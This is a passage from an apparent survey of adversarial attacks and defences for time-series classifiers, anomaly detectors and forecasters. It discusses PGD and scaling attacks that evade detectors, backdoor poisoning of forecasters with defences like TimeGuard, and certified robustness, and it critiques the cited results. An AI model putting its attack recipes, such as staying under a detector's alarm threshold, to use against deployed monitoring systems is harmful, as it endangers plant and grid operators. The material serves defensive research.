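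| Detector and data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED, simulated | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, servers | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The third detector, CLMPPCA, monitored a South Korean satellite. PGD raised its prediction error by a factor of 5 to 42, depending on the subsystem, and the detector then flagged everything as anomalous. Its developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system. When Tariq and colleagues wrote their paper, the system was offline while the developers looked for a defence.

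The MSCRED scores show why one number isn't enough. According to the paper's text and a plot, MSCRED also flagged everything under attack. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and, with about 1% anomalies in the data, a precision of about 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02. The paper instead reports a precision of 0.487 and a recall of 0.500. If these scores are averages over the normal and anomalous classes, they would fit a detector that never raises an alarm. A reader therefore can't tell from them whether the attack made the detector miss anomalies or raise many false alarms. Reporting both the share of real faults missed and the number of false alarms per day would settle this.

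### A foundation model as a second detector

Power grids and factories often have a detector based on the physics of the plant. An attacker who knows this detector can falsify the measurements just enough to mislead the operator without raising the alarm rate noticeably. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, added TimesFM as a second detector that knows nothing about the plant. It works as follows:

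1. TimesFM predicts the next value of each sensor from recent readings.
2. A period without attacks shows how large its errors usually are and how the errors of different sensors vary together.
3. The system squares and adds up the new errors, scaled by their usual size, and raises an alarm if the total is too large.
4. Readings that trigger an alarm don't enter the history from which TimesFM makes its next prediction.

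In simulations of a mass on a spring and of a power grid with 34 measurements, the second detector caught the attacks that the first had missed. It also caught replay attacks, in which the attacker plays back old recordings to hide what the plant is doing. In the spring simulation, it took 20 timestamps, about the length of the recording, to raise sustained alarms. The physics-based detector raised alarms at only three timestamps.

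The attacker in these tests didn't know about the second detector. Anand and colleagues therefore also used the spring with a single sensor to test an attacker who could query the second detector and had to evade both. Over ten trials, this attacker caused an average error of 0.007 in the operator's estimate, compared with 0.637 for an attacker who had to evade only the first detector.

That reduction by a factor of 91 is encouraging, but the attack was weak. It refined each perturbation over only 20 rounds of queries, and Anand and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. TimesFM is also an awkward choice. Of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, it was by far the most vulnerable to PGD, which did about 15 times as much damage to it as SimBA. TimesFM's weights are public, so an attacker can compute gradients on a private copy without querying the detector. The obvious next experiment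 is to run PGD through both detectors at once and measure how much of the reduction remains.

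## Training a model to resist

The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training: the owner attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. As a formula, it is a minimum over a maximum:

min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ max over aᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + aᵢ; w), yᵢ), subject to d(xᵢ, xᵢ + aᵢ) ≤ ε.

Here w stands for the model's parameters, aᵢ for the perturbation of the i-th training series, ℓ for the loss and d for the chosen measure of change. The attacker chooses the perturbations in the inner maximization, and the model's owner chooses the parameters in the outer minimization. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training runs a few steps of PGD on each batch and then updates the parameters on the perturbed series. With seven steps of PGD, training takes about eight times as long.

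Adversarial training adds no filter or detector, so a white-box attack run on the finished model counts as adaptive. But the model learns to resist only the perturbations that the training attack finds.

### When the permitted change alters the label

The formula keeps the label yᵢ for any change the attacker makes within the budget. This is usually safe for small changes to photographs. But in the refrigerator log from earlier, a budget of 0.2 °C lets the attacker raise a peak of 7.9 °C to 8.1 °C, and the model is still trained to label the log "stayed below 8 °C". Another log in the same data set may actually peak at 8.1 °C and carry the opposite label.

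If two series with different labels are less than 2ε apart in an Lp norm, an attacker with budget ε can move both to the point halfway between them, where any answer is wrong for one of the two. In the chlorine data, some series from different classes are at most 0.3 apart in L2, so an L2 budget of 0.15 is enough to do this. An owner can check for this problem before training by counting the series that have a neighbour from another class within 2ε.

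Forecasters, which predict numbers rather than labels, have a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the last reading by w. An attacker who can change that reading by ε can always add |w| · ε to the size of the error, so adversarial training favours a smaller |w|. The model then also reacts less to real changes, so its forecasts may be slow to reflect a real jump in demand in the last hour.

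Still, adversarial training doesn't always measurably reduce clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* reports that it raised the CERN classifier's accuracy under attack by 4.7 to 18.6 points, depending on the test, and its clean accuracy by 0.4 points, or about one of the 296 test windows. The researchers fine-tuned the ordinary model on freshly generated PGD examples, which gave better results than adversarial training from scratch. They suspect that the altered series helped simply by adding to their small training set.

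### Replacing the norm with an alignment kernel

If Lp norms measure the wrong thing, a natural response is to change d. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, did this with the global alignment kernel (GAK). DTW keeps only the cheapest alignment of two series, while GAK adds up all of them:

k(x, z) = Σ exp(−d_π(x, z) / ν), summed over all alignments π, and D(x, z) = −ν · log k(x, z).

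d_π is the total difference along alignment π, and ν sets how much the costlier alignments count. Take x = (0, 1) and z = (0, 0). They have three possible alignments, with totals of 1, 1 and 2, so DTW is 1. D is 0.14 with ν = 1 and 0.93 with ν = 0.1, and it approaches DTW as ν shrinks. Mathematically this is the same smoothing as in Soft-DTW, so a gradient attack can use it.

The method, RO-TS, replaces the hard limit ε with a penalty. The attacker maximises ℓ − λ · D, so a larger distance from the original has to pay for itself in extra loss. Training then goes as follows:

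1. Give every training series its own perturbation, starting at zero, and its own running estimate of k.
2. Draw a batch of 10 to 25 series, add their current perturbations, and update the network to reduce the loss.
3. For each series in the batch, draw a random sample of alignments, leaving out those that match readings half the series or more apart.
4. Mix the sum over this sample into the running estimate of k.
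5. Move each perturbation one step in the direction that raises the loss minus the penalty.
6. Repeat, for at most 500 rounds.

The gradient of log k is the gradient of k divided by k. Sampling gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and denominator, but the ratio of those estimates is biased. The running estimate averages k over rounds to reduce the noise in the denominator. With a fixed number of sampled alignments, the work per step grows in proportion to the length T instead of T².

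Belkhouja and colleagues also prove that the procedure converges. The proof assumes that, for both the network's parameters and the perturbations, the gradient stays steep wherever the solution is far from the best one. They don't show that their networks satisfy this assumption. They say they sampled 15% of all alignments, which is impossible because even the shortest series in their tests, with 30 readings, has more than 10²⁰. They presumably took 15% of some smaller pool.

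The RO-TS paper uses a small convolutional network and nine data sets to compare RO-TS with adversarial training on FGSM or PGD examples, and with stability training, which penalises the network when slight random noise changes its output. On most data sets RO-TS kept the highest accuracy under FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise. The paper plots these results as curves, without a table of clean accuracies, so it gives no figure for the accuracy lost on clean data.

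The most informative experiment ran the same algorithm with L2 in place of the kernel. The L2 version did significantly worse on heartbeats (ECG5000), finger gestures (ERing) and racket sports, and about equally well on control charts and speech movements. This supports the kernel, but not conclusively. The paper gives one penalty weight λ for all experiments, and L2 and D have different scales, so the two versions probably trained on perturbations of different sizes.

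A bigger gap is that every adversarial test used FGSM or PGD, which the paper itself describes as poorly suited to time series. The obvious choice was an attack that shifts events in time, such as the DTW attack that the same three researchers published that year. Models trained on PGD examples did badly against that attack. The results don't show whether RO-TS does better, and it was not tested against any other adaptive attack.

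The kernel doesn't solve the label problem either. With a small ν, it treats a regular and an irregular heartbeat as almost the same series, as DTW does. In practice, the perturbations start at zero and move in small steps, so they may never reach a shift that large. But in that case, the method also benefits less from the kernel than it should in theory.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained forecaster

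Adversarial training from scratch would take a lot of compute for a foundation model, and the owner of a pretrained forecaster often has little data. In the December 2025 revision of their study, Zhang and colleagues report that simple adversarial fine-tuning makes pretrained forecasters substantially more robust, even when the fine-tuning data come from other domains. If this result is confirmed, a provider could fine-tune a model once for all its users.

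Robustness plausibly carries over between domains, because the study found that forecasts depend most on the latest readings in every domain. Training that dampens this sensitivity on traffic data should also dampen it on electricity data. For the same reason, the hardened model may respond more slowly to real changes in both. The abstract of the revision gives no figures for the gain or for the loss of clean accuracy, and mentions no adaptive attack. *Final Defense* (2026), a notice from the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a thesis that also concludes that transferable defences help on new series without further training. The thesis supervisor, Jia Li, is one of Zhang's co-authors, so this isn't independent confirmation.

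The robustness a model gains from training depends heavily on the attack used. PGD did less damage to TimeMoE than SimBA did, even though PGD had access to the gradient. Fine-tuning TimeMoE on PGD examples would therefore train it to resist weak perturbations, and testing it with PGD afterwards would overstate its robustness.

*RobustFTS*, a defence for financial forecasters, trains on perturbations within market-realistic bounds, adds random noise in proportion to local volatility, and raises an alarm when different models disagree. It raised the share of predictions that held up under attack from 12.4% to 73.2%, while error on clean inputs grew by 2%. The alarm caught 89.4% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean inputs, which would be about 20 false alarms a day for a forecaster that runs every minute of a 390-minute trading day. Because the noise is random, the defence also needs an adaptive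 test, in which the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise and tries to keep the models in agreement.

### Training against attacks that a detector misses

Anand and Pappas dropped the norm limit. Their attacker may change the readings by any amount, as long as a detector doesn't raise more alarms than usual. They used Spacetime, a state-space forecaster, which keeps a summary of past readings and updates it with each new one. It predicted one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours.

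The attack climbs the gradient in steps until the detector's score passes its threshold, then undoes the last step. Anand and Pappas started with an ordinary forecaster, attacked 1,000 windows, fine-tuned the model on the altered windows with the true future as the target, and repeated the process. They tried two detectors. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the input, and it flagged inputs that it rebuilt poorly. The other measured the size of the forecast error. For comparison, they also trained a model against PGD with an ordinary limit on changes to the input.

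Anand and Pappas summarise the result as up to 10% lower error under attack. The table shows what this refers to. The last column roughly corrects for the clean error by subtracting it first.

| Limit on the attacker in training and testing | Clean error | Size of attack | Error under attack | Error per unit of attack | Added error per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 46.36 | 634 | 224.9 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
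| Size of the perturbation | 46.35 | 397 | 153.9 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Size of the forecast error | 46.20 | 236 | 107.9 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The 10% is the difference between 0.35 and 0.39. The model trained against the autoencoder had the larger error under attack because it faced a larger attack. Dividing the error by attack size favours this model, since the clean error of about 46 is spread over more units of attack. Subtracting the clean error removes the advantage. A fair comparison would test all three models against attacks of the same size, or with the same detector.

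All three had a lower clean error than the original forecaster's 48.18, which Anand and Pappas attribute to less overfitting. The table has no attacked result for the original forecaster, but they give one for three other data sets, with the autoencoder as the detector:

| Data | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
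| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

On the traffic data, the error under attack fell by 5% and the clean error rose by 6%. On the river flow and births data, most or all of the improvement also appears without an attack, so the model may just have become a better forecaster. Fine-tuning on clean data for the same number of steps would show whether it did.

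On births, the attack hardly raised the error at all, so it gave the model almost nothing to learn from. A much simpler attack shows how weak it was. Anand and Pappas multiply every input reading by the same factor, expecting the forecast to grow in proportion. For a good forecaster, the right factor is about

1 + (δ − s) / ‖y‖,

where δ is the threshold for the size of the forecast error, s a safety margin and ‖y‖ the L2 norm of the true future values. If the load will be 50 kW for each of the next 12 hours, ‖y‖ is 173. With δ − s = 40, the attacker raises all past readings by 23%, and each forecast comes out about 11.5 kW too high.

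The scaling attack needs no access to the model, yet it caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step. On births, the error was 922, against 379.5 for PGD. PGD could have made the same change, so the gap reflects a badly tuned PGD. The scaling formula also uses the true future, although an attacker could substitute their own forecast. Anand and Pappas report the scaling attack's results only for undefended models. They tested the hardened models against attacks that used knowledge of both the model and the detector, but not against this stronger attack.

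Anand and Pappas's analysis of the architecture may prove more useful than their training results. If a state-space forecaster is linear, its forecast is H · u for an input u and a fixed matrix H, and the worst perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 moves the forecast by the largest singular value of H. That value can grow exponentially with the length of the input if the model amplifies its internal state at each step. A factor of 1.05 per step becomes 60 after 84 steps, while 0.95 shrinks to 0.01. An unstable feedback loop in the part that generates the forecast also makes errors grow with the forecast horizon. A designer can limit both kinds of growth without running any attack. The supporting experiment is limited, however, because the trained encoders were stable, with factors of 0.87 to 0.93, so lengthening the input didn't test an unstable encoder.

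### Switching between models

A moving target defence keeps a pool of models and answers each query with a random selection from it, so that an attacker can't tune a perturbation to one fixed model. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) apply this to Transformer forecasters. They copy a trained model many times, add random noise to the parameters of one kind of layer in each copy, and fine-tune every copy on adversarial examples. For each forecast, they draw several copies and average their outputs. They compare this with a simpler version that adds noise to all layers.

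The best result came on household appliance data. With BIM at ε = 0.5, the undefended model's root mean squared error was 3.865 and MorphStrata's was 0.079, a reduction of 98%. With FGSM, the reduction was 24%. But the data are scaled so that the training values run from 0 to 1, which makes ε half of that range. The undefended forecasts under BIM were typically off by almost four times the range, and clipping them to between 0 and 1 would have removed most of that error.

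Restricting the noise to one kind of layer made little consistent difference on the three real data sets. It helped on the appliance data, did about as well as noise in all layers on electricity load, and did worse on weather data under FGSM and PGD. Bhardwaj and colleagues link this to how regular the series are, and also ran the attacks on two artificial data sets, one more regular than the other. Restricting the noise adds at most 1.1% to the training time, whereas training the pool takes 6 to 91 times as long as training one model.

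It isn't clear that switching contributes anything, because every copy in the pools had adversarial training and the undefended model had none. The paper doesn't compare the pools with a single adversarially trained Transformer. It also tests each pool only against the attack used to train it, either PGD or FGSM, and its main text doesn't report errors on clean inputs. The paper defines the right adaptive attack, which maximises the average loss over the whole pool, but leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

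### When the attacker reaches the training data

Adversarial training assumes clean training data. In a backdoor attack on a forecaster, the attacker overwrites short stretches of the training series with a trigger followed by a false continuation, and later inserts the trigger into the model's input to get the false forecast. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts thirteen defences from classification to this problem. In its standard test, the attacker poisons 3% of the timestamps in 30% of the channels.

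Most of the defences failed, for two reasons. The first is that several of them look for suspicious windows, and each window contains all channels, so clean channels dilute the effect of poisoned ones. Suppose a measure of how unusual a window looks is normally 0.5 and drops to 0.1 in poisoned channels. If 30% of the channels are poisoned, the window's average only drops to 0.38, and ordinary variation can hide a change of that size. Defences that try to reconstruct the trigger have the same problem, because they search all channels at once and get a blurred result.

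The second reason is that some defences identify poisoned examples by their loss early in training, but in forecasting, the losses of poisoned and clean windows became similar within a few passes through the data. Because the windows overlap, with 12 readings of history and 12 of future, each altered reading also appears in 24 successive training windows, many of which contain only part of the trigger or the false continuation. These partial windows are hard to predict, which makes poisoned and clean windows even harder to tell apart by loss.

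The table shows results on road traffic for an attack that generates a new trigger to suit the recent data. The third column is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target, so a higher number means a less successful attack.

| Defence | Clean error | Distance from the attacker's target | Needs data known to be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.61 | 14.20 | – |
| TED (filters windows) | 18.61 | 13.95 | No |
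| ABL (uses the training loss) | 18.76 | 14.48 | No |
| Fine-pruning | 18.69 | 19.74 | Yes |
| PDB (plants a harmless backdoor of its own) | 18.97 | 22.40 | Yes |
| TimeGuard | 18.05 | 39.30 | No |

Three further defences are meant to detect the trigger while the model is in use, but they did little better than guessing and made forecasting about 4 to 100 times slower.

TimeGuard makes its decisions separately for each channel. If a window looks poisoned in 30 of 100 channels, the model still learns from the other 70. The loss counts only the pairs of window and channel that are currently in a trusted pool, which TimeGuard builds in three steps:

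1. It trains a second model to predict the past from the future. The attacker designed the trigger to work forwards, so poisoned stretches tend to be hard to predict backwards. TimeGuard keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest backward error in each channel.
2. It also keeps the 20% that least resemble their nearest neighbours, since a backdoor works best when the poisoned windows are much alike. Only windows that pass both filters enter the first pool. If the filters were independent, that would be 4%.
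3. After ten passes of training, it gradually enlarges the pool to half the data. It looks for windows that differ from those still outside the pool, and admits the ones with the lowest loss.

Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the two initial filters are not critical, although the researchers call them that. Without both filters, the distance in the table fell only from 39.3 to 38.6. It fell to 22.9 without the rule about resemblance in the last step, and to 14.9 without separate channels, which is almost as low as with no defence.

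With TimeGuard, the error on clean data stayed within 5% of the undefended model's on the traffic data and fell slightly on the weather data. On ETTm1, the electrical transformer data, it rose by 8% to 14%, and TimeGuard did no better than PDB against the stronger attack. Training took 1.58 times as long as usual.

A forecast can be far from the attacker's target and still be wrong. A perfect defence would return the clean forecast, which the model makes without the trigger and which lies at some fixed distance from the target. A forecast farther away than that contains a different error. With a fixed random trigger, the distance was 104.7 for TimeGuard and 54.7 for PDB, but without the clean forecast's distance for comparison, it is unclear which defence is better.

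Unlike most of the defences in this section, TimeGuard has been tested against an attack designed to evade its filters. Nguyen and colleagues changed the attack so that its poisoned stretches were easy to predict backwards and resembled one another less. The distance from the attacker's target then fell from 39.3 to 30.6, still twice the 15.3 without a defence. These changes also weakened the attack slightly and raised the undefended model's error on clean data from 17.6 to 18.8, which might make an owner suspicious.

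An attacker may also be able to get around TimeGuard by delaying the effect. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor whose false pattern can start some time after the trigger. TimeGuard's measure of resemblance gives the most weight to readings near the boundary between past and future, and a reading five steps away gets less than 5% of the full weight. A pattern that starts later in the forecast might therefore escape the rule that provides much of TimeGuard's protection.

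## Proving a limit on what an attacker can do

A model that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can flip the model's answer. For a linear model such as the fault detector from the first section, one line of arithmetic shows that no change below 0.075 per reading can do so. Deep networks have no such simple formula, so most work on certificates for time series borrows a method from image research that relies on adding noise.

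### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ at every reading. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight L2 guarantee for g. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the procedure:

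1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify a fresh, larger batch and count how often that label comes up.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the label's true share of the votes, at a chosen confidence such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. No change with an L2 norm below 0.64 can alter g's output.

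The proof works because an attacker who moves the series by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the label's share of the votes falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This share reaches one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ = r. Because the fault detector's boundary is flat, the formula gives the exact distance to it. With σ = 0.5, the detector labels about 60% of noisy copies "fault", which gives a radius of 0.12.

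*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) states the guarantee in terms of both the top label's share of the votes and the runner-up's. This gives a larger radius when the votes split among many classes. If the top label has 60% and the next only 20%, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.27, compared with 0.13 using the top label's share alone.

The guarantee holds for g, not f, so the owner has to run the vote on every input in deployment. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, p is only 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, so the radius can't exceed 2.46σ.

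### The same radius on a longer series

A radius of 0.64, spread evenly, covers a change of 0.064 at each of 100 readings but only 0.032 at each of 400. The problem is worse for images, which have more values. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for L2 changes below 0.5. A standard 224 × 224 colour picture has about 150,000 values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly is 0.0013 per value, or a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

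In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024), Dong, Li and colleagues measured radii on six UCR data sets. The table shows some of their results for InceptionTime. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the radius divided by the square root of the series length.

| Data set (readings) | Noise σ | Accuracy | Average radius | Per reading |
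|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF (128) | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.248 | 0.022 |
| CBF (128) | 0.8 | 99.7% | 1.576 | 0.139 |
| CricketX (300) | 0.1 | 82.3% | 0.230 | 0.013 |
| CricketX (300) | 1.6 | 78.5% | 2.078 | 0.120 |
| Chlorine (166) | 0.1 | 82.1% | 0.144 | 0.011 |
| Chlorine (166) | 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.243 | 0.019 |
| Chlorine (166) | 1.6 | 54.8% | 3.228 | 0.251 |

On CBF and CricketX, adding a lot of noise reduces accuracy only slightly. On the chlorine data, the largest radius is probably worthless. All three architectures end up at 54% to 55% accuracy there, which suggests that they give almost every series the most common label, and a classifier that gives every input the same label has an unlimited radius.

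The averages also can't include wrong answers as zeros, because the correctly classified CricketX series would then need an average radius of 0.28 at σ = 0.1, which is more than can be proved with 1,000 copies. Dong and colleagues also plot certified accuracy, which is a better measure because it counts only the series that the model both labels correctly and certifies up to a given radius.

Their own method averages the network's outputs over five fixed masks, each blanking about 10% of the readings. On the chlorine data with σ = 0.4, this more than doubled the average radius, to about 0.54, at roughly the same accuracy. It took a fifth of the training time of an ensemble of five networks. But on a set of synthetic control charts with σ = 1.6, one type of mask cut accuracy from 98.7% to 45.0%.

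### Guarantees for a stream of windows

A certificate for one window doesn't limit how many windows an attacker can spoil by saving up the budget for the right moments. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, instead bound the model's average performance over the whole stream, on a scale from 0 to 1:

fall in performance ≤ w · erf(ε / (2√2 · σ)).

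Here w is the number of readings in a window, ε is the average change per reading, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. The limit depends on the length of the window but not on the length of the stream. The model processes one noisy copy of its input instead of thousands, so it runs as fast as before.

With 96 readings and σ = 0.5, guaranteeing a fall of at most 10 percentage points requires an average change of no more than 0.0013 per reading. An attacker can stay within this limit and still get an altered value into every window by changing only every 96th reading, by 0.125.

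### A certificate on statistical features

An L2 radius is only as useful as L2 is for the data, so some researchers have tried to restate the guarantee in other measures. Belkhouja and Doppa do this for summary statistics, starting with the mean:

1. Choose a shift μ in the mean of each channel, and a covariance for the noise.
2. Classify thousands of copies with noise centred on μ, and as many with noise centred on zero.
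3. If the two sets have different winning labels, decline to certify.
4. Otherwise, use the shares p₁ and p₂ of the top two labels to compute the largest safe shift δ.

The last step relies on the Rényi divergence, which measures how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. Classifying the noisy copies can't make the distributions easier to tell apart. For the winning label to change, the divergence of order α has to be at least

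K = −ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 · [(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)) / 2]^(1/(1−α))).

Shifting one-dimensional noise by δ produces a divergence of αδ²/(2σ²), so the label cannot change while δ² < 2σ²K/α. One then picks the α that allows the largest δ.

The printed theorem divides by the variance, σ², where it should multiply by it. Dong and colleagues quote a bound of the same kind that does multiply by the variance. As printed, the guarantee grows without limit as the noise shrinks. For one channel with σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct formula gives a safe shift of 0.52, while the printed one gives 2.06. If the noise is independent at each of 200 readings, the safe shift falls to about 0.04, because the divergences at all the readings add up.

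A more basic problem is that the paper claims its guarantee for every series whose mean is within δ of the original's, but the proof covers only a shift added to the noise. The claim can't be true, because all z-normalised series have a mean of 0, so any positive δ would force the classifier to give them all the same label. The paper derives its limits for the root mean square, skewness and kurtosis from the limit on the mean, so those limits have the same problem.

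On the WISDM activity recordings, Belkhouja and Doppa report 83% certified accuracy at a shift of zero and about 28% at a shift of 1. They describe the remaining 17% at a shift of zero as vulnerable to attack, but this presumably includes series that the network misclassifies even without an attack, so it is unclear how much clean performance is lost. The 28% is not good evidence of robustness because the radii come from the printed formula.

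### A certificate for time warping

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, derived the first certificate in dynamic time warping (DTW), which compares two series after aligning them in time. It applies to anomaly detectors and converts an ordinary L2 guarantee:

1. *Smooth the score.* Compute the anomaly score of 1,000 noisy copies of the window and take the median, which a few extreme scores can't distort.
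2. *Find the L2 radius r.* If an attacker moves the window by r, the new median stays between the old percentiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ). With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, these are the 16th and 84th. If the 84th percentile is below the alarm threshold, no change of that size can cause a false alarm.
3. *Draw an envelope.* At each timestamp, its edges are the highest and lowest readings up to four timestamps away. The L2 size of whatever part of an altered series lies outside the envelope is a lower limit on the DTW distance.
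4. *Subtract the slack.* Let R be the L2 distance to the farthest series that fits inside the envelope. The lower limit for such a series is zero, so the certificate needs r to be larger than R.

That last condition is hard to meet. For example, a flat window with one spike of height 1 gets no certificate with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies. The spike and the four readings on each side of it all have a slack of 1, so R = √9 = 3, but r can't exceed 1.23. R is this large because the envelope allows all nine readings to change at once, whereas moving the spike by one timestamp is an L2 change of only 1.41. The method suits windows that are smooth compared with the noise.

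When r is larger than R, the paper gives the DTW radius as

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest slack at any timestamp. This assumes that the cheapest attack leaves the envelope at a single reading. That is right if DTW adds up absolute differences, but the paper squares them, and then it's cheaper to leave the envelope by a little at many readings. The safe radius is r − R. With 50 readings, a slack of 0.1 at each and r = 1, the printed formula gives 0.61 and the corrected one 0.29.

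Some of the reported radii are also impossible under the stated settings. They reach 2.35 at σ = 0.5, but a DTW radius can't exceed the L2 radius, and the largest L2 radius that can be proved with 1,000 copies is 1.23. The cause may be the printed formula for the confidence level, which includes one case too many.

The table shows some of the results at σ = 0.5, which are subject to those reservations. In the F1 scores, a whole anomalous stretch counts as found if the detector flags any part of it.

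| Data and detector | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Average radius | Windows certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers (SMD), DeepSVDDTS | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.255 | 93.9% |
| Mars rover (MSL), COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 55.9% |
| UCR-1, COUTA | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69.4% |
| SWAN, TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.013 | 10.6% |
| Credit cards, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9% |

Smoothing greatly reduces the rover detector's performance on clean data but improves the UCR-1 detector's. The credit-card detector has almost perfect certification but is useless. Only 0.17% of that data is anomalous, so a detector that flags everything would have an F1 of about 0.003, and an attacker could not change its output.

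Longer windows make certification harder because the slack adds up over the readings. For COUTA on the server data, the share of certified windows fell from 92.6% with 10 readings per window to 41.1% with 200.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues also ran a DTW attack and report that their defence beat an L2-certified one, with an F1 of 0.948 against 0.761 on UCR-1. But a certificate is calculated after the detector produces its output and doesn't change that output. The advantage must come from something else, perhaps the median or the denoising step in their detector.

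Besides DTW, a certificate can use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one signal has to move, and how far, to match another. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts a certificate of this kind from images to time series.

### Certificates for forecasters

A forecaster's certificate has to limit how far the forecast moves. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* does this for models that output a distribution. The smoothed forecaster adds noise to the history, draws one possible future, and repeats. The distance between two forecasts is W₁, the average gap between their quantiles. For a small change δ in the history,

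W₁ ≤ (‖δ‖₂ / σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(v))) dv,

where G(v) is the forecast probability of a value up to v, and φ is the normal density. If the forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral is simply s, so the forecast moves by at most s/σ for each unit of L2 change.

Suppose a load forecast has a standard deviation of 5 kW and the noise is 1 kW. Changing one reading by 0.3 kW can move the forecast by at most 1.5 kW. Changing all 96 readings by 0.3 kW could move it by up to 14.7 kW, almost three times its standard deviation. The guarantee is therefore not much use against an attacker who controls the whole window.

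Proving a limit on what an attacker can do that holds for every input history requires conditions such as bounds on the forecast's mean and variance. The model's owner can ensure these bounds by capping the model's output.

The experiments measured errors under attack, not the guaranteed limits. They used DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, and noise with a standard deviation equal to half of each reading. Smoothing usually reduced the error under moderate and strong attacks, and sometimes increased it slightly under weak ones. Training on noisy data helped more consistently, but only smoothing comes with a guarantee. Liu, Park and colleagues apply the same kind of smoothing to models that forecast several series at once.

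The paper's second guarantee covers an attacker who controls only the newest reading. The method adds noise to the new readings and to the model's own earlier predictions, but not to the older history. The later forecasts then move at most in proportion to the gap between the new reading and what the model had predicted. In tests where that reading was between a tenth and ten times its true value, this often made the forecasts more stable when the reading was far off. But the model can't distinguish a false reading from a real jump in demand, so its forecasts also respond less to real jumps.

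A forecaster can also be certified without adding noise. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) computes upper and lower limits on a regression network's output over a set of noisy inputs, then checks whether these limits stay within a permitted range. The method overestimates the range of outputs, so passing the check proves that the outputs stay within the permitted range, but a network that fails may still meet the requirement.

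### What the radius doesn't cover

The guarantee does not cover perturbations larger than the radius, and robustness can drop quickly beyond it. Dong and colleagues attacked their smoothed classifiers (σ = 0.4, no masks) using PGD with an L2 budget of 1. The attack succeeded on 96% of the chlorine series, compared with 100% without smoothing. On CricketX, smoothing cut the success rate from 67% to 32%.

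A change can also be small by one distance measure and far outside the certified radius by another. Moving a spike of height 1 by one timestamp changes the series by more than twice the L2 radius of 0.64 in the first example. Such a shift may be the most likely change to a gesture recogniser's input, but the L2 certificate doesn't cover it.

A certificate can hold for a wrong answer as well as a right one. If a detector misses a real fault, the certificate may guarantee that it will still miss the fault after any change within the certified radius. Some of the chlorine series lie within 0.3 of a series from another class. If one of them has a certified radius above 0.3, the classifier must give both series the same label, so at least one of the two labels is wrong.

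## Testing the deployed system and its sensors

Most of the attacks and proofs so far deal with a network and the numbers fed into it. In a deployed system, the readings first pass through filtering, normalisation, padding and windowing, and each step can change the outcome of an attack.

A filter can remove part of a perturbation and change which attack is strongest. Kim and colleagues also tested their router-based attack on WiFi sensing with recordings that the target had filtered using principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns of variation. The filtering weakened their attack more than it weakened a simpler imitation attack, which became the strongest of those tested.

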